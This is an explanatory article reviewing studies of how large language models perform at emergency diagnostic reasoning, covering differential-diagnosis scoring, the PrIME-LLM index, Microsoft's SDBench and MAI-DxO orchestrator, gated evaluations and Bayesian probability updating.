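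An 80% failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing what doctors would score. Rao and colleagues had no physician baseline, and they state that they did not design the study to compare models with clinicians. They still compare the two in their discussion, where they argue that clinicians keep several possibilities open and refine them, whereas LLMs "collapse prematurely" onto single answers.

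The failure rates don't show that models settle on a diagnosis too early, because a model also fails if it names too many diseases, such as twelve when the key has five. To show that, Rao and colleagues would need to count how often the lists were too short, and to show that doctors do better, they would need to test doctors too. The sample answers from o1-preview in Brodeur and colleagues' preprint each list seven or eight diagnoses, so at least some models give alternatives when asked.

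In an interview for Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026), Marc Succi, the corresponding author of the Rao study, said that differential diagnosis was also the weakest skill when the group put the same questions to ChatGPT in February 2023, and that it had improved little since. Succi takes this as a sign that models still can't reason from limited information as a doctor does, but the questions could also be at fault. Which causes are "reasonable" enough to list is partly a matter of opinion, and if the manual's answers are debatable, a better model would keep failing in the same way. Rao and colleagues found that some vignettes were hard for models from every company. They attribute this to broad limits in reasoning, but a disputable answer key would produce the same pattern. Giving the vignettes to twenty emergency physicians would do much to show which explanation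 is right.

Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview with physicians and with GPT-4. On 101 cases for which physicians in an earlier study had written their own lists, o1-preview more often put the correct diagnosis first and more often included it in the top ten. On 70 cases shared with GPT-4, o1-preview gave the exact or a very close diagnosis 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. The two models did equally well on 48 of these cases, o1-preview did better on 17, and GPT-4 did better on five.

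Both sets of cases are public, so they may have been in the models' training data, although comparing o1-preview's results on cases from before and after its training cutoff showed no clear sign of this. Training on the *MSD Manual* vignettes would have raised the scores, so it can't explain the failures.

### The PrIME-LLM index

Rao and colleagues summarised each model's performance in a single number, the Proportional Index of Medical Evaluation for LLMs (PrIME-LLM). They meant it to reward competence throughout the workup and penalise any serious weakness. As Succi told Medical Economics, a plain average can make a model that does very badly on one important skill look better than it is.

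The index comes from a radar chart with five evenly spaced axes. Each axis shows the model's accuracy on one kind of question: differential diagnosis, diagnostic testing, final diagnosis, management or miscellaneous reasoning. Joining the model's five scores makes a five-sided shape. The index is the area of this shape divided by the area it would have if the model scored 100% on all five.

Two neighbouring axes with accuracies *a* and *b* form a triangle, and its area is proportional to *a* × *b*. The whole shape consists of five such triangles. With accuracies *a* to *e* in order around the chart, the index is therefore

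(*ab* + *bc* + *cd* + *de* + *ea*) / 5

These accuracies must include partial credit. If the differential axis counted only fully correct answers, every model would score below 0.20 on it, and no model's index could exceed 0.68, even with perfect scores on everything else. But Grok 4, the top model, had an index of 0.78.

If a model scores 90% on all five skills and its differential diagnosis score then drops to 50%, its average falls by 8 points, from 90% to 82%. Its index falls by 14 points, from 0.81 to 0.67. A model that scores 82% on every skill also gets 0.67, so the larger drop in the index is not the intended penalty for having one weak skill.

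| Accuracy on differential, testing, final diagnosis, management, other (%) | Average | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 90% | 0.81 |
| 50, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 82% | 0.67 |
| 82, 82, 82, 82, 82 | 82% | 0.67 |
| 50, 50, 90, 90, 90 | 74% | 0.55 |
| 74, 74, 74, 74, 74 | 74% | 0.55 |
| 50, 90, 50, 90, 90 | 74% | 0.52 |

Almost all of the extra drop comes from multiplying accuracies together. For a balanced model the index is the accuracy squared, so any loss of accuracy looks bigger, whether it falls on one skill or is spread over five. The index also depends on the order of its axes. Rao and colleagues list differential diagnosis next to testing, and the models tended to do worst on these two skills. A model that is weak at both scores slightly higher than a balanced model with the same average (0.554 against 0.548). The same model would score 0.52 if its weak skills were differential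 and final diagnosis, which are not neighbours.

Rao and colleagues conclude that accuracy hides important differences, because the models' overall accuracy ranged only from 0.81 to 0.90 while the index ranged from 0.64 to 0.78. But squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81, a spread about as wide as the index's. The two measures also rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. Susana Manso García, a general practitioner who assessed the study for Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026), found the index promising but noted that it lacks wide validation. Anyone choosing a model would learn more from the five separate accuracies.

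Within the study, models that their developers had optimised for reasoning averaged 0.76 on the index, and the others averaged 0.67. The reasoning models also tended to be newer, so some of that difference may be due to general progress.

### Listing what could kill the patient

Brodeur and colleagues looked more directly at dangerous conditions in a second experiment, using 20 virtual patients from NEJM Healer, a teaching program run by the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case has four stages: the triage presentation, the patient's answers to questions about other symptoms, the physical examination and the test results. At each stage, o1-preview summarised the problem and gave a ranked list of diagnoses with a justification, producing 80 responses in total. Two physicians scored the responses on the Revised-IDEA scale, a ten-point measure of how well a note documents clinical reasoning.

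They also counted cannot-miss diagnoses, using only the lists from the triage stage, when the least information is available. The dangerous conditions for each patient came from an earlier study of GPT-4 on the same cases, and three physicians had checked them. Two of the 20 cases had no such diagnosis, which left 18.

| Who wrote the note | Perfect documentation scores |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78 of 80 |
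| GPT-4 | 47 of 80 |
| Attending physicians | 28 of 80 |
| Resident physicians (still in training) | 16 of 72 |

o1-preview was far ahead on documentation, but it did not list a significantly higher share of the cannot-miss diagnoses than GPT-4, the attending physicians or the residents. Its median share was 0.92. Brodeur and colleagues call these diagnoses "crucial" and name this result among the limitations of their study.

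Although its median was higher, o1-preview's share was 0.62 or lower in about a quarter of the cases, so it left out more than a third of the conditions that the physicians considered too dangerous to miss. Eighteen cases are too few to show that o1-preview was no better than the doctors, because only a large difference would have reached significance. But the results give no good reason to think that its lead in documentation carries over to listing the dangerous conditions.

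The earlier GPT-4 study suggests why the two measures can give different results. MDedge reports that GPT-4 was the most likely to earn a high documentation score and that residents were the least likely. Yet 13.8% of GPT-4's responses contained some incorrect reasoning, compared with 12.5% for attending physicians and 2.8% for residents. A busy doctor may consider aortic dissection and dismiss it for a good reason without writing any of this down. An LLM writes everything out without extra effort, so a scale that rewards complete notes favors it.

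This experiment comes closest to what an emergency department needs, because it checks for dangerous causes when little is known about the patient. Neither the 78.3% from the conference cases nor the 80% failure rate on the *MSD Manual* vignettes measures that. However, this experiment is the smallest of the three and covers only one fairly old model. Newer models may well do better, but their higher scores on other tests are weak evidence of that, because o1-preview clearly beat GPT-4 on documentation and the conference cases but did not clearly beat it here.

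### Leaving causes out and putting too many in

The most serious error in a list of possible causes is leaving out the disease the patient has. *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality*, the protocol for a trial in emergency departments, cites research finding that misdiagnosis was most common when physicians had never considered the correct diagnosis. Without the right hypothesis, they tended to explain away findings that didn't fit. GPT-5 often did the same on the MedEinst pairs.

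Missing diagnoses can be hard to spot because an incomplete list still looks sensible. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on an LLM that advised clinicians in African primary care. Reviewers judged its reasoning about alternative diagnoses strong in 83% of responses, incomplete in 15%, and seriously deficient or misleading in 1.6%. In one of the serious cases, the model did not suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in her lower right abdomen. Such pain suggests appendicitis, but a pregnancy growing outside the womb can also cause it and can be fatal. The 83% somewhat overstates how well the model makes its own lists, because reviewers also gave full credit when it rightly agreed with a clinician's good list.

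An entry can also be too vague to be useful. *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid* describes a patient whose cancer drug, pembrolizumab, had caused diabetes. GPT-3.5 suggested side effects of cancer treatment, while GPT-4 named the drug and the disease, so only GPT-4's answer was specific enough for a doctor to know to check the patient's blood sugar.

A program can reduce omissions by listing more diagnoses. Neither the Bond score nor the cannot-miss measure penalizes irrelevant entries, so a program that printed every known disease would score perfectly on both. Isabel, a diagnostic program older than today's LLMs, lists up to 100 diagnoses. *Evaluation of medical decision support systems (DDX generators) using real medical cases* reports that Isabel found the target diagnosis in 68% of 50 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. GPT-4 also reached 68% in the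 evaluation that included the pembrolizumab patient, with an average of about 15 different diagnoses over four attempts at each case. The two evaluations used different cases, so the match is partly a coincidence, but GPT-4's shorter lists would be far more useful to a doctor.

Listing more diagnoses has not helped LLMs much so far. In the same evaluation, GPT-3.5 produced about 30 diagnoses per case, twice as many as GPT-4, but included the right one only 48% of the time. The expert physicians who discussed the cases listed about 17. Chan and colleagues found a similar pattern. DeepSeek-R1 gave an average of 11.9 diagnoses per case and included the correct one in 48% of cases, while GPT-4 had given 9.0 and included it in 64%. Their comparison is loose because the two models worked on different sets of cases. Still, a model that doesn't identify the disease seems to add more wrong guesses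 instead.

In a real department, staff have to act on the extra diagnoses. Succi gives the example of a stroke patient whose care is delayed by an hour while staff work through diagnoses that should never have been on the list. Each extra diagnosis may also lead to a scan or blood test, which could produce a false alarm. These are good reasons to penalise unnecessary diagnoses, though the all-or-nothing rule is a crude way to do it.

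In an older study of the Babylon symptom checker, *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, three doctors rated each list as poor, okay, good or excellent without knowing whether the program or a human had written it. A list was "good" if its faults were minor, such as an imperfect order, and "poor" if it left out the most important conditions or included diseases unrelated to the symptoms. These ratings depend on the judges' opinions, but unlike the two rules from April 2026, they distinguish omitting a dissection from mentioning gallstones unnecessarily. Isabel marks the dangerous diseases in its list in red so that a doctor can find them among the other entries.

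## Choosing which questions to ask and which tests to order

A list of possible causes only helps a patient if it leads to the right questions and tests. LLMs already do very well at one version of choosing tests. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and asked which test it would order next. Physicians judged its choice correct in 87.5% of the cases, helpful in another 11%, and unhelpful in 1.5%.

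This is the easier version because the treating doctors have already questioned and examined the patient, run the routine tests and written up their findings. A clinicopathological conference case usually stops just before the test that settled the diagnosis, so the model only has to name that test.

For the 58-year-old man with chest pain, CT angiography of the aorta is the obvious next test once a model has his history and his normal early results. A doctor who knows only his age and that he has chest pain must first think to ask where the pain spread, and must order the earlier tests. The 87.5% result is good evidence that o1-preview knew which test goes with which suspected disease, but much weaker evidence that it could have collected the findings that raised the suspicion.

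### Making the model ask for the evidence

Gated evaluations test whether a model can collect those findings itself. An influential early example is *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2024). It used the hospital records of 2,400 patients with one of four common causes of abdominal pain: appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) and diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). The models had to request the physical examination, blood tests and scans.

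The models diagnosed less accurately than physicians, often ignored guidelines on which tests to order, and misread laboratory results. Their answers also depended on the sequence in which they received information. But these were open models built on Meta's Llama 2, they predated the first reasoning models, and they often failed to follow instructions of any kind. The study is now mainly useful as a record of how early LLMs performed.

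Two years later, an agent did better than physicians on a similar task. 冯 (2026) reports in *堪比内科医生，科学家开发医疗AI模型管理患者* that Jakob Kather's group at Heidelberg University Hospital tested an agent called MIRA on more than 500 emergency cases drawn from real records. MIRA questioned a second agent, which played the patient and answered according to the recorded history, and then chose tests and treatments from more than 85,000 options. Its diagnostic accuracy averaged 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for six physicians from several specialties.

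A menu of 85,000 options gives a model very little hint about what to order, unlike a menu of only a dozen tests. But the 87.8% score is for the final diagnosis, so a model could reach it by choosing tests well or by ordering nearly everything.

### How SDBench works

In a preprint, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft addressed this by putting a price on the workup. Their Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) turns 304 conference cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into gated cases, which give findings only on request.

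The participant, either a model or a physician, begins with a summary of two or three sentences. One summary describes a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever and failing lungs, and includes one blood measurement and imaging that showed cloudy areas in his lungs. The participant can then ask about the patient's history and examination, order tests, or give a diagnosis, which ends the case.

A second LLM, called the gatekeeper, has the full case file and answers each request with only what a doctor could learn from that question or test. It doesn't interpret results or offer hints, and it refuses vague requests, so a participant has to name a specific test instead of asking for "blood work". If one finding would settle the diagnosis, the gatekeeper reveals it only when the participant orders the exact test that shows it.

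Participants often asked for things that the published case didn't mention. In early trials the gatekeeper answered "Not Available", but this showed participants that they weren't following the path to the answer and discouraged other sensible approaches. The gatekeeper now invents a realistic result that fits the rest of the case, without revealing that the result is invented. The chest-pain environment of Wu and colleagues can't invent missing results, and it gives the agent the patient's history all at once instead of making the agent ask for it.

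The gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis, so the results it invents may well fit the disease too neatly, whereas real tests give false positives and false negatives. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers, both real and invented, flagged eight as possible problems, and decided that none had given away the diagnosis. But they were looking for hints and for findings nobody had requested, so their review can't show whether the invented results are as misleading as real ones sometimes are.

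When the participant commits to a diagnosis, a third LLM, the judge, compares it with the published one on a five-point scale.

| Score | Meaning | Counts as correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The same disease, or a more specific version of it | Yes |
| 4 | The right disease with a minor detail missing or slightly wrong; treatment would be largely the same | Yes |
| 3 | The right general type of disease with a major error, or the right diagnosis alongside an unrelated one | No |
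| 2 | Similar only on the surface | No |
| 1 | No meaningful overlap | No |

Microsoft's own physicians graded 112 of the same diagnoses. They disagreed with the judge on five, and thought it was too strict on four of those.

These rules are stricter than the Bond score, which gives full marks to a list with the right disease anywhere in it. On SDBench, adding an unrelated second diagnosis makes a correct answer wrong. SDBench is more lenient about what information is available. When Brodeur and colleagues asked o1-preview for a list of diagnoses, it generally did not have the result of the test that had settled the case. SDBench participants can order that test if they think of it, so their scores depend heavily on asking for the right things.

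The last step is to estimate the cost. A round of questions counts as one physician visit and costs $300, however many questions it contains, and it ends when the participant orders a test. For each test, the software finds the matching billing code and looks up the price charged by a large American health system. Ordering every available scan is therefore expensive. Extra questions in the same round add nothing to the cost, so the least costly approach is to ask everything relevant before ordering any tests.

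That is often good medicine, but a test's price is a poor measure of what matters most in an emergency. SDBench doesn't penalize delays, so a participant loses nothing by waiting for a slow test while a patient's torn aorta gets worse. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a practical system would also have to consider delays, discomfort and the risks of the tests.

Outsiders can run SDBench on newer models. Nori, Daswani and colleagues provide the code and five fully invented cases in *SDBench*, but the journal's cases require a licence.

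### One model playing five doctors

Nori and colleagues also built the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) to take the test. This software guides an existing LLM through a case by having it play five doctors who debate each step.

| Role | Job | Mistake it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Ranks the three most likely diagnoses and revises their probabilities after each finding | Losing track of the alternatives |
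| Dr. Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests per round that best separate the leading diagnoses | Ordering tests that can't change the ranking |
| Dr. Challenger | Points out evidence against the favourite and proposes tests that could disprove it | Premature closure |
| Dr. Stewardship | Suggests cheaper tests that are equally informative and vetoes expensive ones that would add little | Wasteful testing |
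| Dr. Checklist | Checks that test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent | Unusable orders and contradictions |

After the debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, gives a diagnosis.

A test can be sensible for a patient and still be useless for deciding between two diagnoses. Suppose two diseases are equally likely, and one test is positive in 90% of patients with the first disease and 10% of patients with the second. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 9 between the two, so it raises the probability of the first disease from 50% to 90%. Another test is positive in 80% of patients with either disease. A doctor could justify ordering it for each disease separately, but its likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability stays at 50% whatever the result.

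A case in the *Science* version of the study, retold in 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), illustrates the roles. For several months the patient had fallen repeatedly, felt weak in the legs and bruised easily. The patient also had bleeding gums and had lost some teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5, working without the five roles, focused on nerve disorders. It ordered a series of tests, then attributed the symptoms to a combination of factors and missed the real cause.

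MAI-DxO found that the patient rarely ate fruit and had undergone a gastric bypass, which can reduce nutrient absorption. Together with the bleeding gums and lost teeth, this suggested scurvy, a vitamin C deficiency. MAI-DxO ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed the diagnosis.

Dr. Challenger's job is to point out that a nerve disorder could explain the weak legs but not the bleeding gums. Dr. Hypothesis keeps more than one diagnosis on the list, so the panel has alternatives to consider when the leading diagnosis no longer fits. Dr. Test-Chooser then needs a test that distinguishes scurvy from nerve disease, and a vitamin C level does that directly. Dr. Stewardship should object to further expensive nerve tests. GPT-5's training data almost certainly covered scurvy, which is in standard medical textbooks, so its mistake was more likely a failure to apply that information than a lack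 of it.

The preprint describes a similar case in which one question was decisive. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3, working alone, fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan, an EEG and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong. The workup cost $3,431. With the five roles, o3 considered in its first round which poisons a patient might come across in a hospital. It asked about hand sanitizer, the patient admitted drinking it, and a test for toxic alcohols supported the diagnosis. This workup cost $795.

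These examples show what kind of help the roles can give, but not how often they help, because researchers picked them. Tracking only the three *most likely* diagnoses, as Dr. Hypothesis does, also looks risky for emergency medicine, since sudden chest pain has five dangerous causes as well as many harmless ones. Aortic dissection is much rarer than a heart attack or a strained muscle, so it could easily fall outside the top three. Dr. Challenger might bring it back, but its instructions are to attack the leading diagnosis, which doesn't ensure that every potentially fatal cause gets considered.

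### The October 2026 results

The 2025 preprint reported 85.5% accuracy for the best version of MAI-DxO and 20% for physicians. *Science* published newer results on 22 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), and these replace the preprint's figures. The table shows the results for the journal's cases. The exact accuracies for MAI-DxO and physicians with references come from ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), while 字母榜 gives the costs and the figures for plain GPT-5 and the budgeted version. The last column divides the cost per case by the accuracy.

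| Who did the workup | Correct diagnosis | Cost per case | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians without references | about 22% | – | – |
| Physicians with references | 36.1% | $4,725 | about $13,100 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 | about $10,700 |
| MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,430 | about $6,500 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 | about $2,800 |

MAI-DxO's older score of 85.5% came from running several panels on each case, all using o3, and combining their answers. The newer score of 83.2% is for GPT-5 with the five roles, so the drop doesn't mean that MAI-DxO got worse.

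The more important change is that the newer study also reports results for physicians who could use textbooks and online references. In the preprint, physicians had to work from memory, because a search engine could have led them straight to the published case. Physicians with references scored about 14 percentage points higher than those without. If the two groups were otherwise similar, a good part of the physicians' difficulty was that they had forgotten, or never learned, facts about rare diseases that an LLM picks up in training. In that case, recall still counts heavily toward scores on SDBench, which Nori and colleagues designed to test more than recall.

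Most of the gap remained even when the physicians could use references. That isn't surprising, since looking something up requires some idea of what to look for. The physicians were also mainly generalists working alone, and Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, points out that specialists or teams would normally handle such cases.

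### What the model contributes and what the roles add

Most of MAI-DxO's accuracy advantage over physicians seems to come from GPT-5, though much of the coverage credited MAI-DxO itself. In the table, GPT-5 alone was already 43 points ahead of physicians with references. Adding the five roles raised accuracy by another 4.3 points, or about 13 of the 304 cases. In the preprint, the roles gave o3 a similar gain, from 78.6% to 81.9%, which was not statistically significant.

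Changing the model makes a much bigger difference. In the preprint, GPT-4o working alone diagnosed 49.3% of the cases correctly, and o3 diagnosed 78.6% with the same short instructions. Сизов reports the same pattern in the newer study, where much of the improvement came from stronger models and GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 had the best results.

Across the models in the preprint, the roles raised accuracy by an average of 11 points, and weaker models gained more. Nori and colleagues suggest that an explicit list of diagnoses and a fixed procedure for choosing tests help models that struggle to do these things on their own. Stronger models already do more of this without the roles, which would explain their smaller gains.

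The effect on cost is far larger. The five roles cut GPT-5's spending by 35%. The budgeted version of MAI-DxO estimates the price of each order in advance, keeps a running total and can cancel tests that cost too much. It cut spending by 73% and was still two points more accurate than GPT-5 alone. GPT-5 alone therefore spent thousands of dollars per case on tests that were unnecessary for its level of accuracy.

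GPT-5 could reach the right answer, but unless it was told to weigh the value of each test, it spent more on tests than it needed to. This is probably the most informative result for judging how well an LLM chooses tests. Nori and colleagues saw the same pattern when they read cases on which o3 and MAI-DxO disagreed. On its own, o3 tended to order tests that were reasonable for the diseases on its list, without looking for the ones that would remove the most uncertainty for the money.

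It may be unfair to call this a failure of ability. The short instructions told the models to make sure they asked enough questions and ordered enough tests, but did not mention cost. A doctor with those instructions might also order too much. The budgeted version shows that GPT-5 can choose economically when the surrounding software gives it prices and a reason to keep costs down. A hospital using such a model would have to supply both.

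Spending little on tests is not a sign of skill either. In the preprint, models that ordered few tests got 30% to 50% of the cases right, while those that spent $4,000 to $7,900 per case got 70% to 79%. The weaker models saved money by considering fewer diseases, so they never ordered the tests that could have confirmed or excluded the others. This is the more dangerous mistake in an emergency department, where saving $2,000 doesn't justify failing to consider a problem with the aorta.

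EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) stresses that these amounts are estimates from a simulation, not money that a hospital spent or saved. SDBench also can't measure the harm that unnecessary tests do. Every patient in the journal's cases has a real disease, usually a remarkable one. Nori and colleagues say they could not measure false positives because the cases include no healthy patients.

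### More typical emergency cases

The new study added 325 cases from emergency department records, which are closer to ordinary practice. MAI-DxO diagnosed 80.3% of them correctly and physicians 46.8%, according to ICT&health. Its lead was about 34 points, down from 47 on the journal's cases, mostly because the physicians did better.

MAI-DxO did slightly worse, which is odd if these cases are easier. One likely reason is that hospital records are messier than published cases. Wu and colleagues warn that in their emergency cases, the decisive evidence is sometimes missing from the record and the discharge diagnosis used as the answer can be wrong. If these cases have the same problems, neither MAI-DxO nor the physicians could have reached 100%, however good their reasoning.

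The five roles also seem to matter less for emergency patients. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that their benefit was limited in these cases and that the results depended strongly on the underlying model. This makes sense if the roles mainly keep a model from settling on a common disease when the patient has a rare one, because in an emergency department the common disease is usually the correct diagnosis.

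These cases are more typical, but they may not represent everyone who comes to an emergency department. ICT&health describes them as emergency department *admission* records, and the SDBench website describes its hospital cases as similar in form to discharge summaries. If the set includes only admitted patients, it leaves out people like the man with chest pain, who went home without a named disease.

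Unlike the physicians, MAI-DxO also asked for more information about the patient's medical background before it chose any tests. The researchers think this could make workups more efficient, and it clearly did in the hand-sanitizer case. SDBench's prices may also encourage this order, because a long round of questions costs no more than a short one. But a patient with chest pain needs an ECG before a doctor has taken a full history, so a system that has learned from SDBench's prices to ask questions first would need different instructions in an emergency department.

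MIRA led physicians by only about 10 points on emergency cases, less than a third of MAI-DxO's lead. The two systems worked on different cases, and MIRA's physicians scored 78.1% while Microsoft's scored 46.8%. That gap between the two groups of doctors is almost as large as MAI-DxO's lead over Microsoft's group. The size of an AI's advantage in a gated test evidently depends a great deal on which doctors take it, which cases they get and how they have to ask for information.

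### Scoring the requests themselves

SDBench scores the final diagnosis and the cost of the workup, but not whether the participant checked for other conditions that needed to be ruled out. If a patient with sudden chest pain turns out to have had a heart attack, a model that never considered an aortic tear gets the same mark as one that checked for it by asking about back pain and comparing the pulses in both arms.

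Some researchers have therefore scored the workup directly. Satalkin (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, compared the medical AI system Doctorina with eight physicians and four general-purpose LLMs. All of them had to gather information by asking questions, in a study that used 150 invented primary-care consultations in Polish. Doctorina scored 89.4 out of 100 for the quality of its diagnostic workup, and the physicians scored 66.9. Its first-choice diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis in 82% of cases, compared with 57% for the physicians.

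The physicians' lower scores for the workup do not necessarily come only from naming the wrong disease, because a doctor can order the right tests and still guess wrong about the result. Doctorina had no clear advantage over the general models here, as Claude Opus 5 scored slightly higher for management, with Doctorina and Kimi K3 close behind. As with MAI-DxO, much of Doctorina's ability seems to come from the underlying models.

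Google's AMIE, another medical system built on an LLM, also did well at choosing tests. In a study where AMIE and 21 general practitioners worked through 100 scenarios, each covering several visits, AMIE chose treatments and investigations more precisely than the doctors did. Some of that precision came from the current clinical guidelines its designers had given it to work from.

Both studies used invented patients, and neither focused on emergencies. In primary care, a doctor can order a blood test, wait three days and reconsider. Emergency doctors have to choose tests while the patient may be getting worse, and they often order several at once because there isn't time to wait for each result in turn. A high score on a clinic workup is encouraging, but it measures only part of the skill of choosing tests.

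Recognising useful evidence is also different from knowing to ask for it. *From Hindsight to Foresight*, a 2026 study of how LLMs seek evidence, uses separate tasks for picking out the findings that mattered in retrospect and requesting them in advance. In the scurvy case, almost anyone who knows the diagnosis can see that the vitamin C level was the important test and the question about fruit the important question, but choosing them beforehand depends on having thought of scurvy. Naming the next test in a written case, which o1-preview did very well, falls somewhere in between, because the person who wrote the case has already decided which findings to mention.

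In another 2026 evaluation, 32 models requested about 57% of the available findings in the early rounds but only 26% in the last. The drop could be due to premature closure, the mistake that plain GPT-5 seems to have made with the bleeding gums.

But the drop might also be harmless. Early findings tend to be the ones every doctor asks about, such as the pulse, the temperature and where it hurts, while later ones may require a specialised test that few people would think of. A model that already has the right answer also has no reason to collect the rest. Once a scan has shown a torn aorta, for example, ordering another dozen blood tests would delay urgent treatment. To tell whether a model stopped too early, researchers would have to count only the missing findings that could still have changed the diagnosis or the treatment.

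## Updating probabilities when a result comes back

Once a test result comes back, the doctor or model has to decide how much it changes the estimate. Few results in an emergency department settle a diagnosis by themselves. Most make it somewhat more or less likely, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a condition are the chance that it is present divided by the chance that it is absent. A probability of 50% means odds of 1, and a probability of 15% means odds of 15/85, or about 0.18.

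Suppose a doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism and the D-dimer is negative. For illustration, assume that 5% of patients with an embolism test negative, compared with 50% of patients without one. The likelihood ratio of a negative result is then 5/50, or 0.1.

| Probability before the test | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.18 | 0.018 | 1.7% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.1 | 9.1% |

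Counting patients gives the same answer. Among 2,000 patients with a pre-test probability of 15%, 300 have an embolism, and 15 of those test negative. Of the 1,700 patients without an embolism, 850 test negative. So 15 of the 865 patients with a negative result, or 1.7%, have an embolism.

Whether 1.7% is low enough to stop depends on the testing threshold. With a threshold of 2%, the first patient's workup for embolism can stop, while the second patient still needs a CT scan. At that threshold, a negative D-dimer is enough to stop testing anyone whose starting probability was below about 17%. With a threshold of 1%, that limit drops to about 9%, and the first patient needs a scan too. Gulati and colleagues also use a 1% cutoff for low-risk chest pain, but that figure doesn't measure missed embolisms.

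A positive D-dimer is much less informative. Under the same assumptions, its likelihood ratio is 95/50, or 1.9, which raises a 15% probability only to 25%.

The rule also requires a reasonably good idea of how accurate the test is. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) describes tests that leave a doctor less certain whichever result comes back. If a test's sensitivity and specificity could each be anywhere from 40% to 60%, a positive result might lower a probability of 15% to about 10% or raise it to 21%. A negative result might move it over the same range.

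### Five cases with known answers

*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) asked 553 American practitioners, mostly physicians, to estimate the probability of a disease in five short cases before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 the same cases a hundred times each. Brodeur and colleagues later repeated the exercise with o1-preview.

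One case was a pure arithmetic problem that supplied all the numbers. The correct probability after a positive result was 2%. GPT-4's median answer was also 2%, with almost no variation, while the practitioners' median was 95%. GPT-4 could apply Bayes' rule when the question called for it.

The other cases described patients, and the person or model answering had to supply the rest. For three of these cases, the table shows median estimates before and after a positive result, with the midpoint of each reference range for comparison. Each figure in brackets is the likelihood ratio that the change implies, which is approximate because it is calculated from medians.

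| Case | Reference | Practitioners | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 34% to 56% (2.5) | 80% to 95% (5) | 72% to 95% (7) | 70% to 95% (8) |
| Breast cancer | 0.25% to 6% (25) | 5% to 50% (19) | 1.4% to 7.8% (6) | 0.3% to 2.8% (10) |
| Cardiac ischaemia | 2.7% to 6.5% (2.5) | 10% to 70% (21) | 2.5% to 69% (86) | 5% to 11% (2.3) |

In the ischaemia case, which asked whether a patient's heart muscle was short of blood, GPT-4's initial probability estimate was about right. It then treated a positive stress test as overwhelming evidence, when the result should have raised the estimate only a little. GPT-4 had solved the arithmetic problem almost perfectly, but it failed to apply the same rule for updating probabilities when the case described a patient and gave no numbers.

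A final estimate can also be accurate even when the update was wrong. GPT-4's final estimate of 7.8% for breast cancer falls within the reference range of 3% to 9%, but its starting estimate was more than five times too high and then changed too little. Similarly, after a negative result for pneumonia, GPT-4's estimate fell to 25% and the practitioners' to 50%, compared with a reference range of 10% to 19%. GPT-4 was closer partly because it overreacted to the result, which offset some of the error in its starting estimate.

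In every case where Rodman and colleagues asked for an estimate before testing or after a negative result, GPT-4 had a smaller average error than the practitioners. After a positive result, it did better in two cases, about equally well in two and worse in one. Part of its advantage came from consistency. The practitioners' answers varied widely, and the most extreme ones raised their average error even where their median was closer to the truth.

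o1-preview did much the same as GPT-4 overall, except on the stress test, where it made nearly the right update. That is an encouraging result, but it is one case, and the survey had been public since 2021.

Both models got the remaining case wrong. The question referred to a urinary tract infection, but the patient had bacteria in the urine without an infection, which is common and usually harmless. After a positive test, the probability of infection should have been at most 8.3%. GPT-4 and o1-preview both gave 90%. The practitioners' median was 80%, but a quarter of them answered 30% or less, and Rodman and colleagues note that some had recognised that there was no infection. The models seem to have taken the diagnosis in the question as given when updating the probability.

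### Scoring the size of a change against experts

Medical schools have their own test of updating, called script concordance testing. As *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* explains, each question gives a short case and a hypothesis, then adds one new finding. The candidate rates how the finding affects the hypothesis, typically on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

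The score depends on how a panel of experts answered the same question. Suppose the hypothesis is pulmonary embolism, the new finding is a swollen calf, and six of ten panel members chose +1, three chose +2 and one chose 0. The usual scoring method gives full credit for +1, the most common answer, half credit for +2 (three votes against six), and a sixth for 0. This gives some credit for reasonable disagreement, unlike ordinary exam scoring.

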